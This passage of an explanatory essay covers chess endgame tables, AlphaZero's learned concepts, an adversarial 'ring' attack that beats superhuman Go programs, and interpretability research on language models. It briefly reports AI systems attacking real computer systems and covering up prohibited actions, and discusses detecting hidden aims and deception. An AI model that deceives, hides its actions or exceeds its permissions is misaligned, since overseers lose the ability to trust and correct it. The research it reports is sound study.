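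Gwern gave the endgame tables as a counterexample. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, has a small, self-contained explanation, but a move in the middle of a very long forced win is best only because of how all the possible continuations turn out. In Gwern's view, this is a brute fact, and there is probably nothing more to understand, however intelligent the mind. Asking why the move is best would be like asking why the billionth digit of pi is what it is.

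Manheim replied that the tables come from exhaustive search, which requires no special intelligence. There are far too many possible virus designs, for example, for a machine to search them all. To do better than people at designing one, it would need something closer to judgement, so the endgame tables may be little evidence of whether people could understand its results. Another participant questioned whether the long wins are brute facts, since there may be an elegant way to understand these endgames that today's machines can't explain well enough to teach.

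People have learned from some tables. Players had also thought that the endgame of two bishops against a knight was generally drawn, until a table showed that most positions are wins. According to *A Database as a Second*, the grandmaster Jan Timman used published computer analysis of this endgame in 1992. He had paused a game with Jonathan Speelman that could lead to it, studied the analysis before they resumed, and won. Peter Leko, later a challenger for the world championship, worked out a winning method for another endgame as a boy while lying in bed in the dark. According to ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*, he then played it flawlessly against a computer.

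What people want explained also matters. Beginners learn to win with a king and queen against a lone king by confining the enemy king and bringing up their own, although this often takes a few moves longer than the shortest win in the endgame table. There may be no short explanation of why one move wins in 549 moves and another in 551, but there could still be an understandable plan that wins in 700.

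Nobody has found such a plan for the longest wins, but players have had little reason to look. Tournament rules let a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so most of these wins would not count. Gwern's claim is plausible for the exact sequence of fastest moves but remains unproven for the broader question of how to win.

### Search with human-written rules

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. Like other programs of its time, it looked ahead through possible moves and replies and scored the resulting positions. The simplest part of such a score is material, with a pawn worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine.

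Suppose White's queen can take a pawn that a black knight defends. A program that looks only one move ahead scores the capture as a one-point gain for White. But if it also considers Black's reply, the knight can take the queen, leaving White eight points down. The program assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so it rejects the capture. It applies the same assumption to longer sequences, then chooses the move with the best score White can guarantee.

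Programmers add further rules for factors such as the king's safety and how freely the pieces can move. Players supplied most of this knowledge, and anyone can read it in the code. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that the superhuman strength of these early engines came from examining far more continuations than a person can.

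The method of a conventional chess engine can be described briefly. A grandmaster puzzled by a particular move can also see the continuation that led the program to choose it. The continuation may be long, and the reason for the move may still not feel like a chess idea, but a person with unlimited time could check it by the program's own rules. Like Lynch's weather forecast on a mobile phone, a conventional engine gets most of its advantage from speed and scale.

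### How AlphaZero learns and chooses moves

AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and a network with random parameters, and it has never used human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes its two components. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search procedure uses the network repeatedly to look ahead.

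The search can't examine everything, so it divides its attention between moves that the network rates as likely and moves that have turned out well so far. Each time it looks ahead, it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result found for the move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves, and c controls how much the search explores.

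In an invented example with c = 1, the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. After ten tries, the search has examined A eight times with an average result of 0.1, and B twice with an average of 0.4. A's value is 0.1 + 0.8 × 3.16/9, or about 0.38. B's is 0.4 + 0.2 × 3.16/3, or about 0.61, so the search tries B next. If B keeps doing well, it will get most of the tries, and AlphaZero usually plays the move with the most tries.

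AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. If the network's first guess is 80% for move A and 20% for move B, but the search ends up giving 30% of its tries to A and 70% to B, training adjusts the parameters to move the guess towards 30% and 70%. Training also moves the network's estimate of the result towards the actual result of the game. The next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which become the next training examples. The version that McGrath and colleagues studied trained for a million steps, each using 4,096 positions from recent games.

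As with other trained networks, knowing these procedures doesn't explain why the finished network rates one position above another. Its evaluations were good enough for AlphaZero to reliably beat the conventional engines of its day.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath's team, which included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for familiar chess concepts in this network. They trained probes to read these concepts from the network's activity on positions from 100,000 human games. The concepts were the scoring rules of Stockfish 8, a conventional engine, and 116 others that the team wrote. Some were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops, while others required looking ahead, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move.

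Probes could read many of these concepts, at least in part, from the trained network. For most of them, the probes did badly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. The information usually appeared in the first half of the network's 20 main layers.

The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluations from the concepts. When they used only the numbers of pieces on each side, the best weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. Material became important first, while king safety and mobility began to matter later, mostly after 32,000 training steps.

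Before he saw the other results, Kramnik reached a similar conclusion by studying games between versions of the machine from different stages of training. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000, which Kramnik thought valued the pieces only crudely. The version from 64,000 steps won 79 of 100 games against the 32,000-step version and lost one. Kramnik attributed this mainly to better handling of king safety. The two independent methods gave roughly the same history of what the machine learned, which is stronger evidence than the probes alone.

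AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, whereas those of human players became more varied over the centuries. Human players once nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and they gradually came to accept other first moves. AlphaZero began with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. By the end of training, its choice was about as varied as a random choice among seven equally likely moves, compared with about four for top human play in the late twentieth century.

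Separate training runs also produced networks that favored different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, experts consider two replies for Black equally good. One fully trained network gave the first reply a probability of 92.8% and the second 2.0%, while another gave them 5.5% and 89.2%. An explanation of one network's preference may therefore describe only an accident of its training, rather than anything about chess.

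The human concepts leave much of the network unexplained. McGrath and colleagues also used an automatic method to find recurring patterns in its activity, and could not interpret most of those in the later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to between 50% and 65%. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack, or hold the human concepts in a form the probes cannot detect. They may also have discarded information that is no longer needed to choose a move.

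### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Been Kim and their colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have, then tried to teach these concepts to some of the world's best players.

To find promising positions, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training. One was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61% against the other. They picked positions where the two versions chose different moves, since these might depend on something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

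For each position, AlphaZero's search had produced a line of play that it preferred and several that it rejected. The team looked for a pattern of internal activity that was consistently stronger along the preferred line. Suppose the activity consists of only three numbers, which are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 on the preferred line and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 on a rejected one. A pattern that picks out just the first number separates the two, with 0.9 against 0.3. In the real network, which has thousands of numbers in a layer, the team searched for the pattern *v* that had the smallest total weight and satisfied

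*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at each step of the lines they compared. Here *z*⁺ is the activity on the preferred line, *z*⁻ is the activity on the rejected one, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Keeping the total weight small removes parts of the pattern that are not needed. Each pattern that they found was a candidate concept.

Many candidate concepts were useless or applied to only one position, so the team tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn them. In positions involving the concept, this version seldom chose the same move as the finished program. The team trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For a good concept, it improved much faster than it did when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

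The team next tested the concepts for novelty. They recorded the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and reduced each set of recordings to a list of basic patterns. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both tests.

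The novelty test is limited because it compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and because grandmasters may know ideas they rarely get to play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their new concepts may be closely related to old ones, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage.

In one of their puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This takes White an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakens the position of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and have the better position. If Black's pawn were still on its original square, White would have a losing position. Players already know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice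 a queen, but they would not normally combine the two here.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world title holders. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

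| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% correct to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The experiment had no control group of similar grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between, or who saw solutions to unrelated puzzles instead. The participants may have improved because they had practised, or because they had realised that the natural move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility, but think that players at this level are less susceptible because they search for unusual ideas anyway. The two rounds may also have differed in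 difficulty, even though the puzzles were divided between them at random. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the result for each concept rests on one person and about four puzzles per round. The team calls the study a proof of concept.

Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, it is unclear how well they understood them. They could give reasons for some moves; one explained that a quiet queen move stopped a knight, protected a pawn and prepared for a later advance that was "not natural". But Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the puzzles for a concept have in common. They linked one concept to two familiar ideas, controlling more space and recapturing pieces, though they could not state it fully. The grandmasters may have learned to predict AlphaZero's moves in new positions without being able to explain the method behind them.

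Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports a further doubt: science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Scientists would also be unlikely to accept a method they could not fully explain to their colleagues. A chess player can win with good intuition, so chess may be unusually easy to teach this way.

### How human Go players changed

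In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. They try to surround territory and can capture stones by surrounding them completely. In 2016 AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. Strong Go programs soon became freely available, so players could compare their own moves with a superhuman program's.

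In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals' moves became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier recorded games, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new ones.

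TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player who regularly practises with AI, disputes this in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) and thinks the same data suggest that the programs have had a minimal effect on human performance.

The study supports the claim that professionals now make better moves by a program's standard, but it can't establish how many of those moves they understand. This is partly because the program rated the moves. A player who memorises an opening the program rates highly will score well, but may not know how to continue when an opponent does something unexpected. A new move may likewise come from the player's own exploration or from a recent session with a program.

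### A simple way to beat superhuman Go programs

People also found a weakness in Go programs that the programs' strength had hidden. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The trained program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It did not play Go well by ordinary standards, but it led KataGo into serious blunders.

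In the most effective trick, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A competent human player would normally see the danger.

Human experts can use this strategy without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and a member of Wang's team, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo in 2023. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training.

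KataGo's record was good evidence that it would beat the next ordinary opponent, but poor evidence about an opponent looking for a weakness. Strong players rarely build such rings, so millions of normal games would seldom test how well KataGo evaluated them. The weather networks that had never seen a strong hurricane had a similar gap that their overall scores didn't reveal, but a Go player can deliberately create the rare situation in every game.

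An endgame table can't have this kind of weakness because its proof covers every position, including those no sensible player would reach. People can therefore rely on the table completely even if they understand none of the moves in a 549-move win. A professional who understands most of KataGo's moves could still have trusted it too much.

The obvious defence is to train the program to respond correctly to examples of the attack. Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained this way still had the same basic weakness. By 2024, researchers had also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat all of them, mostly with other versions of the ring.

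## Large language models

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. People use it to answer questions, write software and draft letters, so no single score shows when it outperforms them or when it has gone wrong. A Go program is easier to judge because it plays one game, and anyone can count the points at the end.

As of late 2026, the best models are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that these models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. On new tasks with checkable answers, publicly available models succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June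 2026) found that models were more persuasive than debate champions.

Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie in forecasting between ten professionals and the ten best programs. Models do worse at inventing new AI methods. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain, according to Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026).

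### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word-piece, which may be a short word or part of a longer one. The software around the model picks one of the more likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The main stage of training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to the piece that really came next in books, websites and computer code. Later stages favour answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check.

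Large language models are transformers, like the small adding network, but far larger. Given the text "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model starts with a list of several thousand numbers for each word-piece. Each layer reads these lists and adds something to them without overwriting what was there, as *Tracing Thought in Language Models* explains.

Attention layers move information between positions. For the position of "is", an attention layer computes a weight for every earlier position. If "Dallas" gets 0.6, "capital" gets 0.3 and the other words share 0.1, the list for "is" receives a blend that comes mostly from "Dallas". A layer of neurons then processes each position separately. Each neuron computes one number from the list, called its activation, and adds its own fixed pattern to the list in proportion to that number. Large models have dozens of these pairs of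 layers.

At the end, the model turns the last list into a score for each possible next piece. Suppose there are only three candidates, with a score of 4 for Austin, 2 for Houston and 1 for Paris. The model raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and divides each result by their total. Austin gets a probability of 84%, Houston 11% and Paris 4%. People wrote all of these steps, but none of them is specific to capitals or Texas. Whatever the model contains about those is in its parameters.

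### One word on paper

A language model performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, with each parameter it uses to produce a word-piece, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per word-piece. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would take over 6,000 years to produce one word-piece and over 600,000 years to produce a reply of 100 word-pieces.

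Mixture-of-experts models need much less computation for each word-piece. Their neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a small component called a router sends each word-piece to only a few of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per word-piece. The same person would need about 190 years to do the calculations for one word-piece.

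At the end she would know every number that led to "Austin" and could certify that the computer's arithmetic was correct, but she would not know what the numbers stood for. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) gives the example of finding the value 0.42 at neuron 456, from which a reader learns nothing. She also couldn't say whether the model had got to Austin by way of Texas or because "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur together in the training text. Both methods give "Austin" for Dallas, but they would give different answers for other cities. To find out which one the model used, she could replace "Dallas" with "Oakland" and start again, but that would take another 6,000 years.

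### The dispute over black boxes

Some researchers think people already understand these machines. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) argues that "mysterianism", a term from the philosophy of mind for the view that nobody can understand the human mind, has no place in engineering. According to the paper, people know a neural network's structure because they designed and built it, and they also know its purpose and the mathematical function it is trained to approximate. The paper says that calling such a machine a black box is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst", because the mystery helps to sell it. It adds that every computational system, from pendulums to databases, sometimes behaves in ways nobody can predict or control, and that experts still understand these systems.

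Critics accept most of this but say that it leaves out the procedure a model follows. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information: the task it performs, the procedure it follows, and the parts that carry out the procedure. People know a language model's task and parts, but critics say that nobody can yet describe the procedure, which training produced. KataGo's developers knew its design and its aim, but they did not know that it misjudged stones in a ring.

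Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "understanding" means. Guest and her colleagues are right that people know how they built the network and can trace any run of it, and their critics don't deny either point. Both sides also agree that a system can be unpredictable and still well understood. As Guest and her colleagues observe, "understanding" is not a technical term in these debates, which helps explain why people who agree on the facts appear to contradict each other.

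They do disagree about whether understanding one unit of a network amounts to understanding thousands. Guest and colleagues ask what difference the larger number could make. A small example suggests an answer. A single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, like the lender's perceptron, cannot detect whether exactly one of two switches is on, because if each switch alone takes the sum past the threshold, both together take it further. Three units can do it. One responds if at least one switch is on, another responds only if both are, and the third subtracts the second result from the first. The method depends on how the units are connected, so someone who had studied each unit separately would not have found it.

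Guest and colleagues also hold that neural networks are souped-up statistical models and can provide only correlations. This description doesn't easily fit the adding network, which combined waves to answer sums it had never seen. Calling its method a correlation between questions and answers would make the term broad enough to include what a pocket calculator does.

Researchers also disagree about what remains to be understood. Guest and colleagues grant that people do not understand the data a network has stored, and they compare the network to a database. But programmers write a database's lookup procedure, whereas a network acquires its procedure in training, and the data don't determine which one it acquires. Zhong's team trained networks on the same kind of sums and found that some designs learned a procedure called the Clock and others learned one called the Pizza.

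The charge that mystery helps sell these models is partly fair. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". That admission may thrill customers, but it is awkward when the company has to persuade someone that a model is safe. The warning by Guest and colleagues applies better to people who conclude that a model might be conscious because nobody understands it, since not knowing how a model works is no evidence that it has a mind.

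Demichelis thinks it is futile to hope for fully transparent algorithms, because an explanation has to be simpler than the machine and so always leaves something out. Demichelis also borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, in which a linguist hears a stranger say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit and can't tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or its posture. Similarly, when a network labels a picture "wolf", researchers can't tell which part of the picture led to the label. One image classifier seemed to recognise wolves but was in fact detecting the snow in the background.

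That example counts against Demichelis as much as for him, because people did discover that the network was relying on the snow. They can test this by showing it a wolf on grass and a dog in snow and checking how it labels them. Such tests never rule out every possible interpretation, but they rule out the ones that matter to a user. A short explanation can also leave out very little, as the adding network's five waves showed, so how much an explanation of a language model must leave out is an empirical question.

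Anyone who has a large language model's file can read every number in it, so "black box" is a poor name for the model. People who use the term usually mean that they can't explain how the model produces its output.

### Tracing single answers

In 2025 Anthropic published attempts to explain how a model called Claude 3.5 Haiku reached individual answers. Its researchers trained a stand-in for the model's layers of neurons, built from millions of features much like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt (the text a user enters), they mapped which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer. They then changed the matching activity in the original model to see whether the answer changed as the map predicted.

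For the question about Dallas, the map showed that features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that, for this prompt, the model went through the state and did not just link the two cities. Having all the same numbers, as the person with 6,000 years would, does not provide such a map.

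When the researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". In tests with opposites, they replaced the activity for "opposite" with activity for "synonym" in several languages. According to a review of the technical paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the swap needed about four times the normal strength in every language, which suggests that the languages share this mechanism.

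The model adds 36 and 59 using two paths whose results combine at the end, which is unlike how a calculator or a schoolchild does it. One path estimates the total. The other uses only the last digits, and contains a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 together with a number ending in 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The estimate doesn't need to be very accurate, because if it narrows the total to the range from 88 to 97, 95 is the only number ending in 5.

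When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schoolbooks, but the trace showed nothing like it. The model probably learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but learned to do addition separately, in a way that no text describes. Asking a model how it works is therefore a weak substitute for examining its computation.

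*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) offers a broader account that would explain this. It presents evidence that language models have a small set of internal representations they can report on and use for flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. If the adding is automatic, the model's written explanation could not draw on it.

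Independent work on addition both supports and complicates the trace. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), found that three mid-sized models represent each number as a point on a helix, a line that winds through several circles as the numbers grow. They propose that the models add by the Clock method. On a circle that repeats every ten numbers, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. The feature in the trace that turns "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5" could be the same step described differently. It could also be a different method in a different model, which the arguments over the Clock and the Pizza showed is possible.

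Models reuse their machinery for addition in places where a person might not. Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined how the open model Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February.

Anthropic's researchers reported that their maps gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from that quarter. Even for those prompts, a map covers only part of what the model computes, and it takes the attention weights as given, without explaining why attention went where it did. A person needs a few hours to make sense of the map for a prompt of a few dozen words. Each map also explains only one answer. Knowing that the model went through Texas for Dallas makes it likely, but not certain, that it goes through Peru for Cusco.

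### Whether single neurons are readable

These traces relied on a stand-in because most researchers had given up on interpreting the neurons themselves. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts, as long as they rarely interfere with each other. If so, researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could study the network.

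Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was largely a misreading. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the essay treats these two directions, or poles, separately. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, another Alibaba model, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

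Cammarata attributes the way neurons seem to respond to unrelated things to offshoots they grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Some other puzzles came from the tools used to study neurons. A neuron for the Titanic also seemed to respond to unrelated passages because the labelling tool looked only at the text before each point. Researchers then noticed that the next word in those passages was often "boat".

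Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A researcher willing to count "iy" and "do it yourself" as one job will find few neurons with two. The figure also depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes. A better test of a label is whether it predicts anything. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, applies this test to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

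For each word-piece, Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a small share of strong activations. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only the description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

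The 73% is more impressive than the 95%. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" will easily separate the right passages from random ones, most of which have nothing to do with any American state, but separating them from passages about Utah would be harder.

Two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to the model's running lists, as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for questions about both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention the name.

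In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add unrelated concepts in different texts. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that most of these neurons represent something related to the fact, so a fact spread across many neurons can still be understood.

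The first detailed criticism came within weeks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed rose in all four families that don't use a mixture of experts.

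| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per word-piece | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire's experiment left one expert untouched, the one that processes every word-piece. If that expert counts, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent neatness came from the router, which had already sorted the text by the time it reached them. None of this tests whether 90% of neurons have one job. The critics have announced a labelling study for that.

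testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to their unpublished designs. The essay also returns to an original purpose of this research, which was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tried. Results on ordinary text may say little about those, just as KataGo's ordinary games said little about rings.

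If Cammarata is right and every neuron has a good label, someone reading one label a second would need over three days without sleep to read those for the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single word-piece. Working through the arithmetic for that word-piece at the same pace would take about 1,700 years, so the labels would be an enormous gain. But like a list of what each transistor in the MOS 6502 does, they would describe the parts without explaining how they work together.

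### Whether to decode everything

The two best-known teams in the field no longer treat a complete account of how a model works as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems on which it could measure its progress. Neel Nanda, who had led the decoding of the adding network, is a co-author. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break models into parts and describe how all the parts interact. The team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, along with descriptions of models at other levels of detail.

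One argument for accepting partial explanations is urgency. Lindsey writes that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions prohibited. Someone has to find out why, and a complete account is of little use if it arrives after the company has retired the model. Another argument concerns the level of description. An investigator may want to know whether a model's internal activity represented the situation as a test or as real. A single feature could answer that question, and a list of several hundred thousand neurons might only obscure the answer.

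Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* shows some uses of partial knowledge. They chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model, and helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed only to hide it.

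Partial knowledge of a model is much less useful for showing that something is absent. An auditor who finds a neuron that activates when a model writes a deliberate falsehood has learned something, but if she finds none, the model may be honest or may deceive through a part that her tools don't cover. In GraphCast, a feature with no meteorological name mattered a good deal to the forecast. Ruling out a hidden aim requires something close to the complete account that both teams have put aside. Cammarata's findings, if they hold up, make such an account look more reachable than it did when DeepMind's team gave up on it.

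### Concepts with no human counterpart

All of these labels are in human language. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) asks whether models may also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. This differs from calling AI an "alien mind", which usually refers to its origin or abilities. Such a distinction would be more than a new combination of familiar concepts, like a mermaid, which anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand. It would also be more than a missing word. English speakers lack separate basic words for the two blues that Russian distinguishes, but they can see the difference.

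Part of the argument rests on counting the ways to divide the joint states of a set of neurons into two groups. Three neurons that are each either on or off have eight joint states, which can be divided in 2⁸, or 256, ways. Ten neurons have 1,024 joint states, and the number of ways to divide them has 309 digits. Short descriptions can pick out only a tiny fraction of these divisions. But nearly all of the divisions are arbitrary, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that most play no part in what a model does. The counting shows that concepts people lack could exist, but not that any model has one.

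Pierucci and colleagues also argue that researchers' methods favour concepts people already have. A probe needs labelled examples, so a researcher must already have the concept. Even when a tool starts without labels, researchers usually count it as successful if a person can name what it finds. Such tools have found truthfulness, refusal and the Golden Gate Bridge, but they would have done so even if the models also represented much that people could not name. However, people wrote most of the text that language models learn from, which should make the models' distinctions more like human ones. Pierucci and colleagues agree, but see no reason why the overlap should be complete.

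One proposed way to look for exceptions is to search for patterns of activity that meet three criteria. Researchers should be able to find the pattern repeatedly across different texts. Changing it should have specific effects on the model's output, larger than those of a random change of the same size. Attempts to describe it in words should keep failing or disagreeing, while the pattern itself stays the same. A hypothetical example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids its expected ending, an exception that reverses a legal rule, and a late branch in a computer program. "Broken expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be tracking something more exact.

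That feature is hypothetical, and so is their suggestion that a model might have meaningful states halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Evidence that machines have ideas people can't acquire is thin and comes mostly from machines other than language models. The closest case is AlphaZero's new chess concepts. Nobody could state them fully, but grandmasters seem to have partly learned them, so they look more like ideas people can acquire than ones they can't. Cammarata's team does not yet understand 2–4% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B. These are candidates, but the Titanic neuron looked just as strange until someone checked the next word.

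Failure to find a name is therefore weak evidence, because perhaps nobody has looked in the right way. Finding one can also mislead, because AI agents that must write a short description of every neuron will produce one in familiar words whether or not it fits exactly. The 27% of the damage that Tigges's descriptions did not repair could come from careless wording, random variation, or distinctions that the words don't capture, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

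If a model used a concept that has no human name, researchers could still measure when the corresponding pattern is active and predict what happens if they change it. They could then explain part of the model's method, even if they had only a label for the concept, such as "pattern 4,071".

### What developers rely on instead

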